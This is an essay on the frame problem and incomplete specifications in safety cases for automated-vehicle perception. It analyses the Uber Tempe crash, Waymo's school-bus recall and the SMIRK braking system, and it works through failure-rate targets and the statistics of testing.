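The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs can update them when it acts, so that they stay roughly true. In his best-known illustration, a robot's spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon that carries the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon. Its designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions. It has just proved that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and has started a similar proof, when the bomb goes off. While the bomb ticks, a third robot, built to separate relevant effects from irrelevant ones, sits outside the room listing thousands of effects to ignore.

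An instruction to consider only what is relevant is not much help, because relevance depends on the task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard. The robot can now fill the cup, which matters if it is making tea, and the shelf under the cup is now exposed, which matters if it is cleaning the cupboard. Hubert Dreyfus argued that rules about which facts matter in which context lead to a regress. To apply them, a program must recognise the context, but to do that it must already know which features matter, and that depends on a wider context. Jerry Fodor argued that anything could turn out to be relevant to anything else, as in science, so nobody can set the limits of relevance in advance.

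Programmers had a practical reply, which Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. The program revises only the facts it has grounds to treat as changed and leaves the rest alone. This saves a lot of computing, but a robot that moves a cup loses track of the spoon lying in it. McDermott also pointed out that people overlook consequences, so a robot need not be perfect. Fodor answered that human fallibility does not settle which facts to check and which to skip. A reviewer of a safety case is likely to question how its writers made that choice.

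Fodor also objected to the law of inertia itself, the assumption that most things stay the same. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle at a time when his fridge is on, so switching on the fridge changes a property of every particle in the universe. The law therefore holds only if one chooses sensible properties. A less artificial example is a camera on a car. When the car turns a corner, almost every pixel value changes, although the street and the people in it barely change. Software can assume that people and houses persist only after it has found them in the pixels.

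Dennett, Fodor and Dreyfus were writing about how minds work, and mostly about programs that store facts as sentences. Their arguments apply to safety cases only by analogy. People who write a safety case also have to stop listing conditions at some point and assume that the rest do not matter. The analogy does not rule out safety cases, because engineers have months to decide what is relevant, can consult accident records and can revise the list later, whereas Dennett's robots had to decide before a bomb went off.

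### "And nothing else changes"

The connection with software specifications is firmer, because computer scientists made it themselves. In 1993 Alexander Borgida, John Mylopoulos and Reiter published a paper on the frame problem in specifications, whose title begins "And nothing else changes". A procedure's specification usually has a precondition, which must hold before the procedure runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards. For an infusion pump's "set rate" procedure, the precondition might be that the nurse has entered a permitted rate, and the postcondition that the pump's rate equals the entered one. A program that sets the rate correctly but also mutes the alarm meets this specification, because the postcondition covers only the rate.

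The specification writer wants to add "and nothing else changes". Taken literally, this is too strict, because the display, the event log and the estimate of when the bag will be empty must also change. But if the writer lists everything that each procedure must leave alone, the specification again needs the M × N list.

Borgida and his colleagues proposed stating what may change each variable. For the pump, one such statement is that if the alarm setting has changed, the nurse must have pressed the alarm key. Writing these statements also reminds people of effects they forgot to mention. The method works because a programmer can list all the pump's variables, which nobody can do for a city street.

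### Examples in place of a specification

Burton and Herd attribute the semantic gap between intention and specification to the complexity of the environment, the complexity of the system and its interactions with people and other machines, and the transfer of decisions from people to the system. A human driver who reads "give way to pedestrians" knows without further instruction that this includes a man lying in the road but not a face on a bus advertisement. When software takes over the decision, the developers have to supply that understanding in some form.

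In machine learning, engineers supply examples, so Burton and Herd treat the data set as an implicit specification. They build on ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles. It deals with hazards that arise when a triggering condition in the environment exposes an existing weakness in the specification or in the system's performance, although nothing has broken and the software has no bug in the usual sense. Suppose a detector misses people who push bicycles. If the training data contain no such people, the specification is incomplete. If the data contain thousands of them, the detector's performance is inadequate. Engineers need to know which it is, because the first problem calls for more data and the second perhaps for a different model.

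A safety case of this kind has to argue that the data are good enough to stand in for a specification. Burton and Herd say it should show, among other things, that the data cover the operating domain, come from suitable places, include enough known triggering conditions and have accurate labels. Synthetic images largely avoid labelling errors, but they may not look enough like the real road. The argument can also go out of date. If electric scooters become common in a city after the developers collect their images, an assumption about who uses the road becomes false even though the software has not changed.

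Developers train a pedestrian detector because they cannot specify what a pedestrian looks like, but they still need something to compare its outputs with when they test it. They usually have people label the test images, since people can recognise a pedestrian without being able to define one. The labels let developers check the output for each image, but they don't establish that the set of images is complete, because checking that would require the missing specification.

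Labels can also carry the same mistake into training and testing. Suppose the labelling instructions require annotators to mark anyone with a bicycle as a cyclist. The detector learns to classify a woman pushing a bicycle as a cyclist, and its output matches the label on every test image. The software that predicts movement then predicts that she will ride along the lane, when she is walking across it. Collecting the test images separately from the training images would not reveal the problem, because annotators label both sets using the same instructions.

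Engineers can avoid some of this dependence on labels by testing relations between outputs. If they mirror an image, the detector's boxes should move to the mirrored positions. If the detector reports a person in plain view in one frame and again two frames later, it should also report that person in the frame between. Software testers call these checks metamorphic tests, and they do not require anyone to define a pedestrian. But they are weak on their own, because a detector that never reports anybody passes both. Staged trials provide better evidence because engineers know where they put the dummy, but engineers can only stage situations they have thought of.

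### What a missing output means

An object detector returns a list of boxes. The braking software receives the same empty list whether the road is clear, the detector missed someone, or the object in the road belongs to no class that the developers provided. The list can also be empty because the detector gave a person a score of 0.4 and the threshold was 0.5.

Databases often rely on a closed-world assumption, under which any statement not in the database counts as false. This is reasonable for an airline's timetable, because the airline decides which flights exist. Engineers make the same assumption when they design a car to treat an empty list of detected objects as an empty road, but they don't control who is on the road, so the list may omit someone who is there.

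The risk of assuming that an empty list means nobody is present depends on the place. Suppose a detector misses 2% of people and gives no false alarms. On a quiet road, 50 of 1,000 scenes contain a person, so the detector misses one person and returns 951 empty lists, of which one is wrong. Outside a school, 500 of 1,000 scenes contain a person, so the detector misses 10 and returns 510 empty lists, of which one in 51 is wrong. An empty list is therefore much more likely to be wrong outside the school, even though the detector's miss rate is the same in both places.

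Missing labels can also introduce errors during training. Detectors commonly learn to treat every unlabelled part of an image as background, so if an annotator overlooks a half-hidden person, that image trains the detector not to detect similar people.

Some robots use a map that separates "empty" from "not observed". Such a map, called an occupancy grid, divides the surroundings into cells. A laser beam that passes through a cell is evidence that the cell is free, and one that bounces back is evidence that something is there. A cell that no beam has reached stays unknown. A car can then slow down for the unknown space behind a parked van, where a list of boxes would contain nothing at all. (A separate monitor can also flag inputs that look unlike the training data.)

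### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had classified her and what path it had predicted for her. The first classification came from radar data and the rest from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

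| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
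| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

The sensors detected her in good time. The software had four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other". It predicted an object's path from the typical goal of its class and from its previously tracked positions. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using those earlier positions. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. So with nearly every new label, the software treated a woman walking across the road as a new, stationary object. When a label lasted long enough for a prediction, the software assumed that she was travelling along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do.

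The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even the correct classification might not have been enough, because the software didn't assign an explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crossing either. It could predict that such a pedestrian would cross, but only from the pedestrian's measured speed and only if the classification stayed the same. The NTSB concludes that the design did not take jaywalking pedestrians into account.

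The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking because it worried about false alarms. After the delay, the design did not allow hard braking merely to make a collision less severe. The software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

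The limits were a deceleration of 7 m/s² and a rate of change of deceleration of 5 m/s³. At 20 m/s, or about 45 mph, a car that brakes within them takes 1.4 seconds to reach full braking and covers about 26 metres in that time. It then needs another 16 metres to stop, for a total of 42 metres, or about 2.1 seconds of travel at the original speed. A correct prediction 5.6 seconds before impact, or even 2.5 seconds before, would therefore have left the car room to stop without emergency braking.

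The software lacked the frame axiom that relabelling an object does not change how it has been moving, so it treated a new label as a change in the object's past motion. Uber later changed the system to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes. The gap concerning people who cross away from a crossing is of a different kind, because the developers had left a common human action out of their assumptions about the road.

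Neither gap fully explains the death. The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB found that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber's safety culture and the decision to switch off the Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results suggest that engineers can protect people against some gaps in one component by keeping a simpler one that works differently.

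### Waymo and the school buses

A more recent case followed a software update to Waymo's driverless cars. In the United States, drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo's explanation is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

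The cars had a feature to stop them from impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. It caused no known trouble of this kind until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could determine that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle and move off to clear the path. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to this behaviour.

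Each rule is sensible by itself. Cars should wait for a school bus that is picking up children, and they should not block buses. The software lacked an effective priority between the rules when both seem to apply. The update can also be read as an example of the frame problem. The update's makers intended to change the predictions "and nothing else", but another part of the system used those predictions, so behaviour around school buses changed too. Engineers can rule out such an effect only if they know what depends on the part they are changing or retest everything.

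Waymo installed a fix in all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025, but on 12 January 2026 one of its cars in Austin, Texas, passed a school bus that was loading pupils. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car had stopped correctly and prompted a remote worker to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Human drivers in five other vehicles also passed the bus. The fix concerned the conflict between the two rules, but this failure followed a human answer that the software accepted. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

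On 9 November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo reported it complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) also reports Waymo's reply that its cars have received no citations since March 2026. The later incidents weaken any claim that repairing one identified fault made the cars safe around school buses, but they may have several causes, so they do not prove that the original fault remained.

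### Restricting the domain

The most direct response to an incomplete specification is to reduce what it has to cover. Critics on Dreyfus's side of the debate lend this some support, since they pointed out that classical AI's successes came in narrow domains such as chess, where the relevant facts are fixed in advance. Engineers can aim for the same advantage by keeping the operational design domain small, as Borg and colleagues did with SMIRK.

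Uber's test route in Tempe was already limited to an 11.2-mile loop, which Uber had mapped in detail and its test vehicles had driven about 50,000 times. Operators could switch on the software only on routes that Uber had mapped this way. Four no-crossing signs for pedestrians stood near the crash site. Yet when the city counted pedestrians over one day at the NTSB's request, it recorded 66 along about 500 feet of that road, though a nearby musical event probably raised the number.

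A restriction works if someone or something can enforce it. The software could check the car's position against a map, and a safety driver could end a test in heavy rain, but neither could keep people off the road. A fenced track comes much closer, so it is easier to defend the assumption that nobody will cross there. A safety case for a public street should assume that people will sometimes do what the signs forbid.

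### Detecting any obstacle

Engineers can also drop the word "pedestrian" and require the car to avoid anything solid in its path. This removes much of the semantic gap. A wheelchair, a fallen tree and a woman with a bicycle all count, whatever their class, and engineers can check with a tape measure whether the car located them correctly.

Uber's software detected an unknown object 5.2 seconds before the crash, but treated it as stationary and to the side of the car's path. A requirement to detect obstacles therefore has to include their movement, and the car must keep tracking an object it can't classify. Classification remains useful for prediction, since a child at the kerb may move suddenly while a post will not. A cautious design could use the class to add possible movements, but never to rule out a movement that the measurements support.

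False alarms are the main drawback. Steam, spray and a drifting plastic bag can all look like obstacles, and Uber introduced its one-second delay because it feared braking for hazards that did not exist. If the developers want the car to ignore plastic bags, the software has to recognise them, so the specification depends on object classes again. These recognition errors are at least easier to control, because the car brakes for any object that the software fails to recognise as harmless.

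Obstacle detection also does not help a car follow rules that depend on what a signal means. A school bus on the far side of the road may not be in the car's way, but the car has to stop when the bus's red lights are flashing because they mean that children may be about to cross.

### Causal models of the operating domain

A causal model is a diagram of conditions, such as rain, time of day, glare and missed pedestrians, with an arrow from each condition to the ones it directly affects. Burton and Herd suggest causal safety analyses to find the root causes of a trained model's weaknesses. A diagram of the whole operating domain is also useful for the frame problem, because engineers who draw no arrow between two conditions are claiming that neither directly affects the other. Like Reiter's definitions, the diagram lists what can change each property and leaves the non-effects implicit.

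With ten yes-or-no conditions, a table of the probabilities of all combinations needs 1,023 independent numbers. If each condition has at most two direct causes, the engineers need at most four numbers per condition, or at most 40 in all.

The arrows also matter when engineers interpret test results. Suppose a detector misses 5% of people at dusk and 1% in daylight, whether or not it is raining. Engineers test it on 1,000 encounters in rain, 800 of them at dusk, and on 1,000 in dry weather, 200 of them at dusk. It misses 42 people in the rain and 18 in the dry. From these totals, rain seems to more than double the miss rate, so the manufacturer might ban driving in the rain and still allow it at dusk. With a diagram that has an arrow from darkness to misses, the engineers can see that they should compare wet and dry encounters at the same time of day, where the miss rates are equal.

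Data can show that a causal diagram is missing an arrow. For example, if misses still varied with rain among encounters at the same time of day, the diagram would be wrong. A missing condition is harder to notice. If nobody thought of people crossing between junctions, the diagram has no node for this condition, and no test compares it with anything else. Causal models make the engineers' assumptions about relevance easier to review, but the engineers still have to list the conditions themselves.

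### Letting large models learn relevance

Large language models appear to offer another way to avoid Dreyfus's regress, which arises when a programmer tries to write rules for what is relevant. Nobody writes such rules for these models, which learn from vast amounts of text in which people mention only what matters. Given a description of someone lifting a cup with a spoon in it, a model can usually work out where the spoon is.

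*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) tests how current models handle the frame problem when it is posed as a natural-language prompt. Such a test is informative about reasoning but less informative about a car, because whoever writes the prompt has already described the scene and decided what to mention. At Tempe, the difficulty was getting from sensor readings to a correct description.

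Other writers doubt that learning removes the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites arguments that it arises for neural networks too. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) describes a "prediction frame problem", in which neural language models are limited to their training data and their architecture fixes which symbols they can process. It concludes that such models suit only well-defined, static environments. That conclusion seems too strong for large models, which cope with many topics that nobody listed for them, but it fits a detector with four classes much better.

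Even a model with excellent judgement about relevance would leave a gap in the safety case. Reviewers could read the A320's braking rule to look for a missing exception, but they cannot do this with the model's parameters, so the manufacturer has to test the model's judgement on examples that people have chosen and labelled. A large model might still help by proposing hazards that the engineers have overlooked, even if its list is incomplete. The engineers can check each suggestion by analysis or in a staged trial, without relying on the model's judgement while the car is driving.

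## Setting an acceptable failure rate

No detector finds every pedestrian, so a manufacturer has to claim a maximum failure rate for its detector and persuade a reviewer that the rate is low enough. The claim means little unless the manufacturer also specifies what counts as a failure and under which conditions the maximum applies.

### The safety contract

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, calls the basic requirement a safety contract. It is a slightly more detailed version of the rule that Burton and Herd use:

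for every input i in I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M_S(i))

As before, the output must meet the guarantees G whenever the assumptions A hold. I is the set of all possible inputs, such as camera frames. M_S is the whole machine-learning system, including the trained model and any software that checks or corrects its output.

Writing G is most of the work. Burton's example is the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road", which is too vague to test. Engineers have to specify what counts as a pedestrian, the distance at which the system must detect one, how much of the pedestrian can be hidden from view, and how many consecutive misses the vehicle can tolerate before it does something dangerous.

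Since any realistic model breaks the contract for some inputs, Burton also gives a probabilistic form:

(sum of P(i) over inputs where A and G both hold) / (sum of P(i) over inputs where A holds) ≥ AC

P(i) is the probability that input i occurs in the operational design domain, and the probabilities add up to 1. The fraction is the probability that the output meets the guarantees, given that the assumptions hold. AC is the acceptance criterion, written here as a minimum probability of success, so an AC of 0.9999 allows one failure in 10,000.

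Suppose that 80% of a car's inputs come from daylight, 15% from dusk and 5% from snow, and that the assumptions exclude snow. The detector meets its guarantees on 99.9% of daylight inputs and 99% of dusk inputs. Among inputs that satisfy the assumptions, the success probability is (0.80 × 0.999 + 0.15 × 0.99) / 0.95 ≈ 0.9976, so the failure rate is about 0.24%. This figure excludes snow, so the safety case needs a separate argument that the car will not drive in snow.

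In practice engineers count failures in a test set:

λ = (test inputs that satisfy A but violate G) / (test inputs that satisfy A)

They then check whether 1 − λ reaches AC. A count gives every test input the same weight, however rare it is on the road. In the example, where the true failure rate is 0.24%, a test set with equal numbers of daylight and dusk frames would give a rate of 0.55%, and one with only daylight frames would give 0.1%. Burton points out that nobody can fully know the real distribution of inputs for something as complex as road traffic, so every measured rate is an approximation.

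### Whether software can have a failure rate

Some engineers would object to calculating a failure rate for software at all. A relay wears out at an unpredictable time, so it makes sense to give relays an hourly failure rate. But a faulty program gives the same wrong output whenever it receives the same input in the same state, so there seems to be nothing random to measure.

Safety standards reflect this view, as Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) explain in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sets target failure rates for functions that run continuously, such as collision avoidance, and target failure probabilities for functions that run on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, but engineers apply these targets only to random faults. Similarly, certification guidance for large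 aircraft gives a figure of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a failure that would destroy the aircraft, while certifiers judge software by the rigour of its development.

Kläs and colleagues reply that a systematic fault does harm only when an input activates it, and that engineers can estimate how often this will happen. Inputs arrive at random, so a detector that fails on one in 10,000 of the frames it receives on the road has that failure rate, even if it always gives the same answer to the same frame. Kläs and colleagues find this approach particularly reasonable for trained components because these very probably still contain faults, and good techniques exist for estimating how often inputs activate them.

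The reply is sound, but it makes the failure rate depend on both the software and its surroundings. Consider a detector that never recognises people pushing bicycles. If one pedestrian in 10,000 pushes a bicycle, this fault causes a miss rate of 0.01%. In a university town where one in 50 does, the same fault causes a miss rate of 2%. A rate measured in one place is therefore weak evidence about another, unless engineers can show that the mix of inputs is similar.

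The objection also still partly holds when engineers combine components. If two relays each fail independently on one demand in 1,000, both fail on one in a million. Two copies of the same detector that process the same frame fail together, so the second copy doesn't reduce the failure rate. Failures can also coincide across a fleet, since thousands of cars with the same model may all face low winter sun on the same afternoon. And a failure rate doesn't predict how often a detector will fail when someone chooses its inputs deliberately, for example by wearing a pattern that defeats it. ISO 21448, the main road-vehicle standard for hazards caused by a system's performance limits, excludes deliberate attacks.

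### Where the limit comes from

One of several established principles for deciding how much risk is tolerable is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, under which engineers keep reducing the risk until further reduction would cost more than it is reasonably worth. ALARP sets no fixed failure rate, and the required level of safety rises as better methods become affordable. But a system that misses one stop sign in 200 might be the best anyone can reasonably build and still be far too dangerous to drive a car.

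Other principles use a comparison. GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good", requires a new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) suggests that GAMAB could be used for automated driving where data on the existing system are available. A positive risk balance requires automated vehicles to cause fewer crashes on average than human drivers. That average can improve while one group of road users becomes less safe. The new United Nations rules make a similar comparison, with a competent human driver. A stricter principle, minimum endogenous mortality, requires that a technical system add very little to the risk of death that people already face.

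Kläs and colleagues recommend that developers argue both that they have reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable and that the failure probability is below a numerical target. Developers support the first claim with the measures they took at every stage of development, and the second with evidence from specification, testing and operation. Careful design and analysis help to reach the target but do not count as evidence that it has been reached.

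A numerical target and ALARP each cover a weakness in the other. The target rules out a product that is still too dangerous after its developers have done their best. ALARP matters most when the target is easy to meet. For example, a manufacturer may want to add a warning light that uses a trained model to a machine that has never had one because the risk is small. Even an unreliable warning is better than none, so the target may be very lenient. Under ALARP, the developers must still remove faults that take little effort to fix.

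The numerical line can be quite detailed. Kläs and colleagues use the example of a component that recognises stop signs in Germany. A safety-related failure occurs when it misses a stop sign without warning the rest of the vehicle that it may be wrong, and the target is a probability below 0.002. False alarms do not count towards this target. The vehicle may also leave the conditions that the developers tested, for example by crossing into France or meeting a new design of sign. Since nobody can test all such cases, Kläs and colleagues assume the worst, which is that the component always fails in them:

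failure probability ≤ p_test × (1 − p_out) + p_out

Here p_test is the upper limit on the failure probability that the developers infer from tests within the intended conditions, and p_out is the probability of being outside them. If p_out is 0.0005, p_test can be at most (0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005), or about 0.0015. Being outside the intended conditions therefore accounts for a quarter of the permitted risk, however well the component performs within them. In the example, p_out also grows over time as signs and streets change. Once it reaches 0.002, no test result can satisfy the target, and the developers have to update the component or its intended conditions.

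Burton and McDermid doubt that a single figure for the whole vehicle is enough. They mention a target of 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour, which they attribute to the European Union's rules on automated driving. A manufacturer can hardly demonstrate this before launch, because it amounts to one event in about 1,140 years of non-stop driving. Driving conditions also vary so much that results from one kind of road are weak evidence about another, and both roads and software change. Burton and McDermid also want criteria for particular scenarios, and a regulator that monitors vehicles in service and acts if the accident rate exceeds the target. The drawback is that some of the evidence then arrives only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

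### What the road-vehicle standards add

ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to define acceptance criteria for each safety goal, along with validation targets, which are measurable values that support the claim that the criteria are met. Burton and McDermid note that the standard gives no guidance on how to set the numbers. Under the standard, manufacturers search for triggering conditions, change the design or restrict the operating conditions to deal with the ones they find, and then argue that the remaining unknown ones are rare enough.

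The safety contract makes the standard's distinction between specification and performance insufficiencies more precise. A specification insufficiency is a mistake or gap in the assumptions A, the guarantees G or the acceptance criterion. A performance insufficiency is a weakness that makes the system's output violate G. Burton and Herd give poor generalisation and brittleness as examples, and trace some of these weaknesses to a mismatch between model and task. A model that is too simple can miss important relationships, and one that is too complex can fit accidental details of the training data.

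The failure rate λ reflects only performance insufficiencies. If Uber's developers had written a guarantee that covered only pedestrians at crossings, their software could have met it every time and still hit the woman in Tempe. Burton and Herd add that engineers often cannot measure G directly, so they measure related properties, such as robustness to sensor noise, and assume that good values make G likely. The safety case should include that assumption, because a specification insufficiency can go unnoticed in it.

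ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, applies these ideas to the AI components of production vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It covers insufficient outputs together with systematic errors and random hardware errors, which older standards treat separately. According to ISO's summary, the draft covers deriving safety requirements, data quality, system design, testing and the evidence for the safety argument. It is mainly about machine learning but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. ISO has listed this first edition as "to be revised" since 10 February 2026.

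### From accidents per hour to missed frames

A target for the vehicle has to become a target for the detector before the detector's developers can use it. Suppose that the vehicle may cause 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour and that its makers allot a tenth of this, 10⁻⁸, to missed pedestrians. The car has to brake for a pedestrian once in 100 hours. A separate radar-based system prevents the collision in 99% of the cases in which the detector fails. The calculation is then:

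hazardous events per hour = encounters per hour × P(detector fails in an encounter) × P(backup fails, given that the detector failed)

10⁻⁸ = 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻²

The detector may therefore fail in at most one encounter in 10,000. The last factor is the easiest to get wrong. If heavy rain impairs both systems, the backup might fail in half of the cases in which the detector fails, and the detector's allowable failure rate would fall from 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

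Developers usually measure misses per frame, so they also have to allow for misses that recur on the same person. Suppose the detector misses 1% of frames and harm requires ten misses in a row, or one second at ten frames per second. The probability of ten misses in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, if misses are independent, but 10⁻² if they always recur on the same people.

Real detectors fall between the two. In a simple model, let r be the probability that a miss in one frame is followed by a miss in the next. The probability of ten misses in a given stretch of ten frames is then 0.01 × r⁹.

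| Probability that another miss follows a miss | Probability of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 50% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 60% | 10⁻⁴ |
| 90% | 4 × 10⁻³ |
| 100% (fully persistent) | 10⁻² |

All five detectors miss 1% of frames, but only those with r of about 60% or less stay within the allowance of 10⁻⁴. A longer encounter contains more stretches of ten frames, which makes the intermediate cases somewhat worse. Consecutive video frames show the same person in the same clothes and nearly the same light, so independence is the least plausible assumption in the table. Burton therefore lists both a maximum number of successive errors and the average failure rate among the guarantees a contract can contain.

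### SMIRK from requirement to result

The safety case that Borg and colleagues published for SMIRK, a simulated emergency-braking system, is a complete example of these steps. The top requirement is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. When the radar reports an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a trained detector decides whether the camera image shows a pedestrian.

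The team identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking needlessly, which it calls ghost braking. A missed pedestrian is very likely to die, but a human driver is present and can still brake. Ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver can do almost nothing about it. Consistent with these judgements, the detector may miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres but may produce false positives in only 0.1% of images. This reasoning would not justify the 7% limit for a driverless car, which has nobody to brake.

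The team took the required detection rate of 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance, adapted other limits from earlier research, and checked that the limits were workable for SMIRK. It derived none of them from a tolerable number of accidents, so an otherwise very thorough case lacks the step from vehicle-level risk to model metrics.

The team set the detector's score threshold at 0.448 and added a safety cage to meet the limit on false positives. The cage includes a second network that reconstructs the part of the image around a detected object. It reconstructs familiar objects well, so a large error suggests that the object is unlike the training data. In that case, SMIRK does not brake. Engineers who had not built the model tested it on 208,884 separate images.

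| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The last row does not support Borg and colleagues' conclusion that the system meets every requirement. The written requirement allows the detector to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, but the results apply a limit of 3%. With the safety cage, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

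The cage reduced false positives within 80 metres from 330 to 23 but increased misses from 210 to 2,972, adding about nine misses for each false positive it removed. Burton describes safety assurance as an optimisation problem because a model may have to satisfy conflicting criteria, and this trade-off is a clear example. Its value cannot be judged from the percentages alone.

The published counts also show that misses cluster strongly, even in a simulator with clear weather and a single pedestrian. With the cage, the system missed about 2% of pedestrian images within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, about 0.4% of five-frame sequences would contain two or more, but the measured share is 2.3%, about six times as many. For the detector alone, the share would be about 0.002% if misses were independent, but the measured share is 0.13%. In use, the cage's design adds to the clustering,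 because once SMIRK has rejected an object as unfamiliar, it rejects that object in every later frame.

Misses also clustered at the edge of the image. In 1,031 images, the pedestrian was touching the edge, usually while entering or leaving view. The detector missed 16% of these pedestrians on its own and 22% with the cage, although its overall miss rate within 50 metres was well below the 7% limit.

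The percentages also depend on how the terms are defined. The detection rate of 94.4% is a share of all images, including those without a pedestrian. Among images with a pedestrian, the rate is 98.0%. The team counted a detection as correct only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least half of the area they cover together. A loosely drawn box around a real child can therefore count as a false positive, even though braking for that child would be right. Most of the 23 false positives that remained with the cage were of this kind.

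These results are not failure rates on a road, because the team generated the images from a regular grid of speeds, angles and distances rather than in the proportions that Burton's P(i) requires. RISE, the Swedish research institute that hosts the software, forbids its use in real vehicles.

Finally, the team tested the whole system in 25 simulated pedestrian scenarios. SMIRK began to brake at the first possible frame in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, a person 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had hardly slowed when it hit them. In the other, the person started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before the collision. The team chose the scenarios to cover combinations of conditions, not to match how often they occur, so two in 25 is not a failure rate either. A lower vehicle speed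 might have prevented the collisions, but a stricter limit on missed pedestrians would not have, because the detector met its requirements in both cases.

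## What testing can show about rare failures

SMIRK hit the pedestrian in two of its 25 simulated scenarios. Passing all 25 would have shown little about its failure rate, even if the team had drawn the scenarios at random from real traffic. A system that fails in one encounter in nine has about a 5% chance of passing 25 random encounters. Tolerable failure rates for a car are thousands of times lower, so showing that a car meets them takes proportionally more trials.

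### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers who want 95% confidence choose n so that a system with failure rate p would pass the whole test only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so n is about 3/p. A detector that is allowed to fail in at most one encounter in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure. If a car has to brake for a pedestrian once in 100 hours, those encounters take about 3 million hours of driving.

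The same rule works for distance. Showing with 95% confidence that an automated car meets a published target of one collision per 3.85 million km requires about 11.6 million km without a collision. The 95% means that a car no better than the target would pass at most one such test in 20, not that the claim has a 95% chance of being true.

A single collision changes the sum. Engineers then need a distance over which a car at the limit would have *at most one* collision only 5% of the time. If m is the number of collisions that such a car would have on average over that distance, the condition is

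e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05

which gives m ≈ 4.74 instead of 3. The distance rises to about 18.3 million km, and with two collisions it rises to about 24.2 million km. Engineers should fix the plan in advance. If they intend to drive 11.6 million km but carry on to 18.3 million whenever they see one collision, a car at the limit gets a second chance, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

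A test that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. A car with half the permitted collision rate would complete 11.6 million km without a collision only about 22% of the time, and a car with a tenth of the permitted rate about 74% of the time. Larger tests that allow some failures reject fewer good systems. For their stop-sign component, Kläs and colleagues want 99.99% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.002. A test that allows no misses would need about 4,600 images, but a component with a true miss rate of 0.001 would pass it only 1% of the time. A test with 100,000 images could allow up to 148 misses, and a component with a true miss rate of 0.001 would almost certainly pass.

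### The classic limits

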